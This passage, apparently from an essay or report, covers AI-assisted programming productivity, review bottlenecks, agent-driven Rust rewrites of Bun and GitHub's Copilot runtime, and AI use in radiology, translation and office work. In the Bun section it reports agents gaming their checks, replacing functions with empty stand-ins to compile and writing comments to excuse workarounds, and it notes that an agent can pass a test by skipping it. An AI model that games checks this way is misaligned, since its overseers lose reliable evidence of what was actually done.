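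Programmers call an old system full of such hidden constraints "brownfield". Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, explains that the code no longer fully describes how such a system behaves, because other teams have come to depend on things that nobody wrote down. He mentions a view that AI-written code is brownfield from its first day, since nobody on the team made its decisions one at a time. That seems right for the developer reading the code, who can ask the agent why it did something but gets more generated text to check.

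Other changes are far easier to check than to write. Doctorow's example is style sheets, the files that control how a web page looks. Getting one to work in every version of every browser is fiddly, but a developer can check it by opening the page in several browsers. So whether checking code takes less work than writing it depends heavily on the task, and trials of AI-assisted programming have produced very different results.

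### The slowdown of 2025 and what followed

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

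That result is now out of date. It concerned early 2025 tools and developers who already knew the code well, who probably had the least to gain from a machine's suggestions. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results alongside those of the first trial.

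| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning members of that group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

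A reanalysis supports METR's suspicion. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most. On tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the speed-up was 12%. Developers were holding back tasks like these, so the overall speed-up would presumably have been higher if they had submitted them all.

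Some field experiments had already found large gains. Before agents were common, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues gave thousands of developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company access to GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool. They completed about a quarter more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The experiments counted finished tasks but not any extra time colleagues spent reviewing them.

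By late 2026 the tools were much better, and METR's newest experiment no longer included a group working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the more capable Fable 5. METR randomly assigned people one of the models and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the better model made people 1.8 times as fast.

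METR has also tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole company. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to help from AI, though the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Readers can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the assessment.

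So the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to present tools. But the recent evidence comes mostly from tasks where success can be measured automatically. For example, timing a program shows whether it runs faster, without anyone reading the code. Someone still has to review the code to check whether the cancel button leaves the shop's accounts in order.

### When output outruns review

A team can write code faster than it can approve it. In the invented example below, agents double the number of changes a team writes, but reviewers send more of them back for a second attempt.

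| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per day | 20 | 40 |
| Share sent back once | 20% | 50% |
| Reviews needed per day | 24 | 60 |
| Reviews the team can do per day | 25 | 25 |
| Changes finished per day | 20 | about 17 |

The team writes twice as much but finishes less, because each finished change now takes 1.5 reviews instead of 1.2. The backlog of unfinished changes grows by about 23 a day. While those changes wait, developers update the rest of the program, so some of them no longer fit and need more work. The team can fix this by moving people from writing to reviewing, since agents have freed some of their time. Reviewers can also clear the backlog by reading less carefully, which wouldn't show in any of these numbers.

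The best evidence on real companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using the later adopters to estimate what would have happened without the tools. Both simple coding assistants and agents made people more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of software rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often included requests for revisions. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, supplied the data and checked the paper only for confidential information.

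These results are bad news for firms that hoped to work faster, but moderately reassuring about the reviewers. If most reviewers had started approving everything, comments and requests for revision would have fallen. They seem to have kept objecting, at least on average, though it is less clear why they objected more. The code may have been worse, the changes may have been larger, or reviewers may have trusted a machine less than a colleague.

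Open-source projects offer some evidence on code quality, though it predates the agents of 2026. Hao He and colleagues studied projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects' output jumped at first and then fell back, while their code stayed more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checking tools. Code can be complex or set off warnings and still work well, but complex code takes longer to read, which adds work for whoever reviews the next change.

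Senior developers may bear more of that burden than juniors. Feiyang Xu and colleagues found that after Copilot arrived, less experienced contributors to open-source projects produced more code, which needed more rework. The core developers, who knew the projects best, reviewed more code and wrote less of their own. A company that measured only its juniors' output would consider the tool a success and miss the extra work for senior developers.

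Even without a queue, writing code faster saves less than people might expect. Writing code is only 25% to 35% of the work in producing software, according to Dubach (2026). If the share is 30% and AI halves it, the total work falls by 15%. If review was 10% of the work and now takes 50% longer, the saving shrinks by a third, to 10%.

Some changes have also become too large for anyone to read. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its review screen to open a pull request of a million lines with hundreds of comments. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read it, well over a year of full-time work, so whoever approves such a change must be relying on something other than reading it.

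Uber has software check automated code changes before developers review them. Its AutoClean system removes old feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off and that developers often leave behind once the feature is permanent. AI agents and other tools make each deletion and repair whatever it breaks. A separate system, CodeCourt, then validates the result before the team that owns the code reviews it. AutoClean has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). Deleting unused code suits automated checking because the program should behave exactly as it did before. The owners still make the final decision, though if CodeCourt works well they will seldom find anything wrong.

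None of these measurements shows how many more faults now reach users. A firm could count outages and reversed changes, but both rise with the volume of code. It would need to publish the rate per change as well as the total to show whether its reviewers were missing more faults.

### Who likes the new job

Developers who can choose their tools often like AI a great deal. METR's participants, who had a median of ten years' experience, turned down paid work on their own projects because half of it would have been without AI. One said going back to working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Refusing money is stronger evidence that they like AI than a favorable survey answer, but it doesn't show that AI made them faster. METR's first trial suggests that people can like a tool that slows them down. They may value the reduced effort for its own sake.

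Other developers describe being overwhelmed. Sourcegraph's *On owning a codebase* claims that everyone in the trade has felt exhausted by the "deluge" of AI-written code that needs review. Its evidence is conversations with engineering managers, and Sourcegraph sells tools for managing large bodies of code, so it benefits if customers see the volume of code as a problem. Scheiber's independent interviews at Amazon produced similar accounts, but a reporter looking for a story about discontent doesn't choose programmers at random.

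Doctorow explains such differences by saying that people enjoy AI when they control how they use it, which fits METR's volunteers well. But he also says that the coders who love AI are almost all senior, which makes it hard to know whether choice or seniority matters more. Experienced programmers may enjoy AI because nobody forces it on them, or because they can quickly tell when it has gone wrong. A company could separate the two effects by making AI optional for some randomly chosen teams and giving the others quotas that assume AI use, then comparing how tired and satisfied people at each level of experience became.

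In Xu's results, the senior developers had more reviewing to do. They may have been free to use Copilot however they liked, but they couldn't control how much Copilot-written code other people sent them. The same developer can be a centaur when writing code with AI and something closer to a reverse centaur when reviewing the team's pull requests.

Reviewing also makes developers responsible for code they didn't write. The team that owns the software usually has to fix it when it fails, sometimes at night. A developer who wrote the code can often guess where the fault is, but one who only approved it must first work out how it was supposed to function. So when developers feel that a program is no longer theirs, their reasons for complaining may be practical as well as sentimental.

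### Eleven days with Bun

In each of two large rewrites from 2026, one engineer supervised agents that wrote far more code than anyone could read. Both seem to have gone well, although at first they look like extreme cases of the reviewer's problem.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks for years, and Sumner was tired of worrying about them at bedtime. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines looked impractical. Such rewrites were notorious for running late. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years because the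 old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days in May. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, the AI he used. At Anthropic's list prices, the agents' work would have cost about $165,000.

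Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it record the answers in a guide. Then he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others were told to assume the code was wrong and look for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. In one case the reviewing agents found that the new code would release the same piece of memory twice, although it had passed the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run.

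At its peak, the system ran about 64 agents and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, day and night, to finish them in 11 days. He read much of the new code side by side with the old, but spent most of his time watching the agents' output for signs that the process was going wrong.

Agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes within two minutes of the first full run. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, some of them replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

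Sumner merged the new version only when it passed all of Bun's existing tests on all six platforms Bun supports. He checked by hand that the tests were running, since an agent can make a test pass by skipping it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a line that checks whether something is true) runs in every version of a program. The agents translated one that contained a step the program needed into a kind of Rust assertion that is left out of the version users receive, so the step was left out too. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during editing worked in the developers' version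 but broke for some users.

Even a well-rested reviewer could easily have missed that line. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, though some of the fixes came after the translation. Anthropic moved its own coding tool onto the new version in June. Sumner reports that the tool started 10% faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

### GitHub's slower rebuild

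GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. Agents translated it from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, into more than 800,000 lines of Rust over about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Stephen Toub of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He estimated that the work took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

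GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Even so, no human read all 800,000 lines. If the pull requests contained all of the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each, and reading one at 400 lines an hour would take about two working days.

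GitHub replaced one component at a time, shipping 135 releases in the process. If something broke after a release, the team had only a few changes to check. Sumner had also considered working in stages, but decided that the temporary code needed to join the old and new halves would cause more trouble than it saved. Each engineer picked the method that suited his program, and both seem to have worked.

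### What made the supervision bearable

Automatic tests did most of the checking. Bun's tests include more than a million checks, and the agents ran them repeatedly. The vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect don't affect tests, so a test is as likely to catch a given fault on the eleventh day as on the first. Bun's tests were also written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could use them unchanged on both the old program and the new one.

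But tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so a supervisor who relies on them needs to know how good they are. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that runs the old and new versions of a program on identical inputs and compares the results. It then introduces deliberate defects to see whether the tests catch them. This works like a sentinel task, but it measures the tests instead of a worker, and no one has to look for fake errors.

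The engineers could also compare the new code with the old program. Sumner could put two versions of a function side by side and ask whether they did the same thing, which is a much narrower question than whether the code is right. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss behavior that is hidden in the old system. New features are harder because people often discover what they want only by trying it. The shop's new cancel button has no earlier version to compare with, so the developer has to decide what it should do before writing a test for it. Many of the pull requests that fill review queues are for new features.

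The engineers' control over the work probably mattered as much as the tests. Sumner chose the project, the tool and the method, and he could stop the agents at any time. When he noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it, so a single correction could improve thousands of lines. Most checkers achieve much less with each correction. For example, a radiologist who notices that the AI keeps confusing scars with tumors can only correct it one x-ray at a time.

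Measured by the four questions, Sumner was a centaur, even though machines wrote nearly all the code and he spent most of his time checking their output. He was also responsible for the errors and published a list of them under his own name, but he had decided for himself how much evidence he needed before accepting the new version. Neither he nor Toub measured how tiring the work was. Both work for companies that sell the tools they used, and engineers are less likely to write long articles about rewrites that fail.

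The Amazon programmers in Scheiber's report could use similar tools and still have a much worse job. If an agent made the same mistake for the tenth time, a programmer's best response might be to spend two days improving the tests or the agent's instructions. Meanwhile, the programmer would approve no code and fall behind on the quota.

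## Radiologists, translators and office workers as checkers

Jarred Sumner could run a million automatic checks on the code his agents wrote. Radiologists, translators and office workers rarely have comparable checks, so they have to judge a machine's output by reading it. Researchers have tested AI in radiology with large randomized trials. Translation agencies have paid people to correct machine translations for decades, while many office workers started using chatbots before anyone had redesigned their jobs.

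### Who looks first

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. When software also analyzes the images, the order matters because people who see a machine's answer tend to adopt it.

The AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The AI and the other radiologist judge the images separately, and radiologists then discuss the suspicious cases. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The AI can also determine how many people read each mammogram.

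In a third arrangement, the AI drafts the diagnosis and a radiologist corrects and signs it, as in the sales pitch Doctorow describes. This carries the greatest risk of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that experience gives only partial protection, but its figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, because the AI was fictitious and erred far more often than a real product would.

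Drafts do save some time. In a 2025 study, Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine compared nearly 24,000 x-rays that radiologists had reported with or without an AI draft. The average report took 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without, so radiologists worked about 18% faster, and the quality was about the same. Newer systems may save more, but Doctorow's imaginary hospital needs its radiologists to work ten times as fast.

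### The Swedish screening trial

The largest trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used AI as a filter. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but radiologists saw these marks only after finishing a first reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results. The last row of the table comes from the follow-up two years later.

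| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised the detection rate by 29%. The number of women recalled who turned out not to have cancer hardly differed (772 and 765).

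Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so it also matters how many cancers appear between screenings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that radiologists could do far fewer readings without a large rise in these cancers, but it didn't measure whether fewer women died.

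The trial was designed so that radiologists would know the risk score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an image was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. The design thus makes deliberate use of the prevalence effect. In the first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, the software sorted the women as follows:

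| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist reading the high-risk group finds one cancer for every 14 women, often enough to stay alert. But about two-thirds of all readings were of the low-risk group, where a radiologist might go for months without finding one. Readers could miss more cancers there because the software's low-risk rating leads them not to expect any. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers an AI had failed to flag when they worked alone, and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. In MASAI, any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere, since AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% for two readers without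 AI.

A hospital could save much more time by letting the software clear the low-risk group on its own, a design Lång and colleagues list as one possibility. But Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, point out that radiologists use normal images to recalibrate their sense of healthy anatomy, and that reading only complex cases all day may be stressful. Content moderators face a similar problem when a filter removes the harmless posts from their queue.

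### Less reading, more burnout

MASAI's researchers counted readings but didn't measure how long each took or how the radiologists felt. For *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at Chinese hospitals in 2023. The radiologists reported how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year and completed a standard burnout questionnaire. Liu and colleagues counted those who used it "regularly" or "consistently" as AI users.

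Burnout affected 42.9% of users and 37.3% of non-users. But users also worked longer hours and read more images, a median of 131 a day instead of 100. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3. Workload mattered much more. Burnout was up to 66% more common among radiologists with heavy workloads than among those with lighter ones.

The link between AI use and burnout also depended on attitudes to AI. Among radiologists who knew little about AI or didn't trust it, those who used it consistently had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of those who seldom or never did. Among radiologists who accepted AI, the ratio was 1.3. The survey didn't cover whether they had chosen the tool, so it can't show whether being made to use it explains the difference. Exhausted radiologists may also turn to AI for help, which would produce the same link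 even if AI caused no burnout.

Another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found the opposite, according to Parikh and Lexa. The longer radiologists had used AI, the less burnout they reported. Radiologists may get used to the software, or those who hate it may leave. The two surveys don't establish whether AI makes radiologists more or less exhausted.

Even if Liu's result is right, it doesn't contradict MASAI, partly because the work was different. In screening, nearly all the women are healthy and the radiologist only decides whether to recall them. A hospital radiologist has to work out what is wrong with a sick patient. Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI shortened readings when the image was normal but lengthened them when it wasn't, because the radiologist had more findings to consider. Parikh and Lexa add that some radiologists now write a justification in their reports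 whenever they overrule the AI. The extra writing takes time, but they have reason to worry, since mock jurors are harder on radiologists who overrule a correct AI.

The employer also decides how to use the time AI saves. Suppose a radiologist does 100 readings a day for 50 women, and AI cuts this to 56. If the hospital then assigns the radiologist 90 women, the number of readings returns to about 100. The hospital screens far more women, and may screen them better, but the radiologist is no less busy. This could well happen in China, where the volume of medical images is growing 7.5 times as fast as the number of radiologists. A trial of what AI makes possible and a survey of how people feel in hospitals that used the saved time for something else can therefore both be accurate, even if their results seem to conflict.

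### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors had worried for years about the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but they had little direct evidence of it until *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers in Poland. Endoscopists there use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination, and from then on they used it in randomly chosen examinations.

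Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was unlikely to be chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

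The main objection is that patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Even in the examinations that did use AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Since such software clearly raises detection in randomized trials (from 40% to 55% in one that Sánchez describes), something else was probably lowering the rate in the second period.

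Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The endoscopists may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software's signal, which might disappear as quickly as it formed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal". So the Polish study gives a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence that AI has made them worse. It also can't resolve Bainbridge's more serious question of whether people who train with the software from the start will ever learn to work without it.

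### Translators and the price of a correction

Translators have corrected machines for longer than almost any other workers. In post-editing, a translator compares a machine's translation with the original, sentence by sentence, and fixes the errors. An agency may ask for "light" post-editing, which only has to make the text accurate and understandable, or "full" post-editing, which should make it as good as a human translator's work.

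In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that post-editing machine translations took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. By 2013 machine translation had improved enough that Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning found post-editing was faster than ordinary translation and produced better results. They tested professional translators working from English into Arabic, French and German.

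Antonio Toral, Martijn Wieling and Andy Way ran a harder test in 2018, asking six professional translators to put a chapter of a fantasy novel into Catalan. The translators produced 36% more words an hour when they corrected a neural network's draft than when they translated from scratch. They typed less and paused less often, but their pauses were longer, presumably because they had to read and judge the draft before changing it. When Joss Moorkens and colleagues asked the same translators which method they preferred, all six chose translating from scratch, mostly because it gave them more freedom.

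Their preference may also reflect a loss of quality that error counts don't measure. In 2019 Toral found that post-edited texts used simpler, more uniform language than ordinary translations and stayed closer to the original's wording. A translator who starts with an acceptable sentence has little reason to look for a better one. Machine translation has improved greatly since these studies, so today's translators probably save more time. But they may also find less to correct and be more tempted to leave a dull sentence alone.

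Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing, so translators earn less per hour unless they work fast enough to make up for the discount. Suppose, with invented rates, that a translator does 500 words an hour at 10 cents each and earns $50. Working 36% faster, the translator does 680 words, but at 6 cents each earns only $40.80. At that speed, any discount above about 26% lowers the translator's hourly income. Because the rate per word is flat, a machine draft too poor to speed up the work would cut that income to $30 an hour.

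Some agencies try to avoid this by paying translators according to how much they change. This pays them for fixing bad drafts but gives them almost nothing for checking a sentence that was already right, even though they had to read it in both languages to find out. It also rewards needless changes. As in Yin's model of paying for accuracy, confirming a correct output takes work but leaves no evidence of that work.

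The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The 787 respondents also included writers, illustrators and other members, and people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Literary translators are also a small part of the trade, and the survey gives no information about translators whose agencies had moved them to post-editing years earlier.

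### Botsitting and workslop

Office workers rarely have "checker" in their job description, so researchers mostly ask them how they spend their time. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia. Glean, which sells workplace AI, published the survey, and several of the researchers work at universities. On average, workers estimated that each week AI saved them 11 hours and they spent 6.4 hours on "botsitting", the work of making AI usable.

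That figure covers more than correcting AI, although it is often taken to measure only that. Workers spent 2.3 of the 6.4 hours giving the AI information it lacked, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other cleanup. Having to give AI the background to a task is not necessarily a sign that it has failed, since human colleagues need background too. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who had gained least.

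Hinds and colleagues write that botsitting is swallowing the gains from AI. On their own figures, it would take up a little over half of those gains, leaving 4.6 hours a week. If workers had already subtracted botsitting when they estimated the 11 hours, the full 11 would remain. These estimates may be far off, since programmers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Glean also has an interest in the conclusion that workers do better when AI has more of their organization's context.

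In the survey, about 41% of users said they sometimes delivered AI work they couldn't explain, 39% sometimes delivered work they hadn't fully checked, and 12% used output they thought was wrong. The survey also found that 69% admitted to "botshitting", or passing on AI work that they hadn't checked, didn't understand or couldn't defend. That total is less informative than the separate answers because it includes people who used a tool their employer hadn't approved, and they may have checked its output carefully.

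Office workers also differ from radiologists in where they put the blame. When AI-assisted work failed, 40% blamed the AI and 29% blamed themselves, and 28% admitted they had blamed the AI for their own mistake. Blaming the AI in this way is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

Someone else then has to deal with the unchecked work. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't move the task forward. Of the 1,150 American employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and each instance took almost two hours to deal with on average. But recipients can't be sure that a bad memo came from an AI, and the survey didn't measure how much time employees wasted on colleagues' bad memos before AI. The Glean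 survey suggests that the problem is common but often smaller, since 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month and it typically took them about 20 minutes each time.

### Tired by supervision, busy by choice

Julie Bedard and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, popularized the term "AI brain fry" in March 2026, defining it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. In their survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. Workers whose AI needed close oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose AI needed little. But people who used AI to offload repetitive tasks reported less burnout. The same tool may therefore tire people who have to supervise it and relieve those who can give it dull work. Because the survey was taken at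 a single point in time, it can't rule out that tired people find supervision harder.

An observational study shows more clearly how the work grows. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 at an American technology company with about 200 employees, and interviewed more than 40 of them. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to other people, kept several tasks running at once, and sent the AI requests during lunch or just before leaving for the evening. Engineers had to review and repair code that colleagues in other jobs had written with AI.

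This doesn't easily fit a simple picture of the reverse centaur, because nobody imposed a quota. The employees chose the tools and, at least at first, enjoyed what they could do with them. But as work sped up, everyone came to expect the faster pace, and an employee who returned to the old one would have looked slow. Voluntary use can therefore have much the same effect as a quota. The study covers one enthusiastic company, and it isn't entirely independent of the botsitting survey, because Ranganathan worked on both.

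### The tasks that people enjoy

At the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jaspreet Ranjit and colleagues presented evidence that AI may take over the enjoyable parts of people's jobs first. People might mind checking less if it took over the tedious parts instead. According to *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, including whether each task made them happy, gave them freedom or called for new ideas. They then used language models to simulate ratings for about 10,000 tasks. To estimate which tasks AI could soon perform or speed up, they used an existing measure that matches task descriptions with AI patents.

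The tasks AI could do tended to be the ones that workers found more creative, enjoyable and free, such as an art director's basic layout design. The tasks it was less able to do involved more emotional awareness and contact with people, such as helping students with personal problems. If software produces the first layout, the art director is left to choose and correct, much like the post-editor.

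The study measures what AI might do, not what employers have done with it. A patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. Language models produced most of the ratings, although the main patterns held when the researchers used only human ratings. Speeding up an enjoyable task also doesn't necessarily spoil it. An art director who can try twenty layouts in an afternoon may like the job more.

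In the botsitting survey, 51% of workers said AI had already automated meaningful work they would have preferred to keep, and 57% wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to. These answers are compatible if workers want to choose which tasks they hand over.

### Volume, errors and pay

| | Who sets the volume | How errors come to light | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
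| Screening radiologists | The hospital or screening program | A later cancer diagnosis, which a registry records | Little evidence of change |
| Translators | The agency or client, through deadlines and rates | A reader or second translator notices, or nobody does | Lower rates per word |
| Office workers | Managers, colleagues and often the workers themselves | A colleague has to redo the work | Usually the same salary |

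Screening has by far the best record of its errors. MASAI used Sweden's cancer registry to count the cancers that screening had missed and calculate how well AI and radiologists worked together. But a missed cancer may take two years to appear, which is too late to warn a radiologist who has started to rely too much on the software. Translators may never hear about the errors they missed, because many clients can't read one of the two languages. In an office, the recipient often finds the error within days, but nobody records it, so the employer sees how much time AI saved the sender but not how much the recipient lost.

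Translators are the clearest case of a buyer capturing the benefit, because agencies can lower the rate per word as soon as the machine improves. Radiologists could face a less obvious pay cut. Many American practices tie pay to productivity units that, as Parikh and Lexa note, don't reflect a case's complexity. If AI handles the quick, normal images, a radiologist paid this way is left with the slower ones and earns less in the same hours.

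A salary protects office workers from that, but it also means they gain nothing directly from finishing early. In the botsitting survey, 32% said they hid their use of AI, and Hinds and colleagues suggest that they do so because those who finish early are given more work. Hiding their use of AI lets workers keep some of the time it saves, but their managers may then not know which documents came from an AI and need a closer check.

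## What makes this work better or worse for workers

An office worker who finishes early with an AI's help can keep quiet about it and use the time for something else, but a warehouse picker can't, because the scanner times every pause. The office worker has more control over the day, and researchers have studied since the 1970s whether such control protects health.

### Demands and control

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed what became known as the job demand-control model. Demands are how much work a job involves and how fast it has to be done. Control is how much say workers have over their work, and how far the job lets them use and develop their skills. Karasek predicted that high demands would do the most harm when control was low, a combination researchers call job strain.

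The reasoning is that a heavy workload puts people on alert. Workers with control can respond by reordering tasks, pausing or fixing the cause of the trouble, while those without it stay on alert and can only try to keep up, like a picker whose next rack is already arriving. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun was demanding too, but he could stop the agents or change their instructions. Karasek called jobs with high demands and high control "active" and expected people to learn from them. In "passive" jobs, which have few demands and little control, he expected people to lose their skills, much as Bainbridge feared for operators who watch a plant that rarely fails.

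Job strain predicts illness, but only modestly. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies of heart disease, and in 2017 Ida Madsen and colleagues did something similar for clinical depression. Both teams compared published results with data not yet published on the question.

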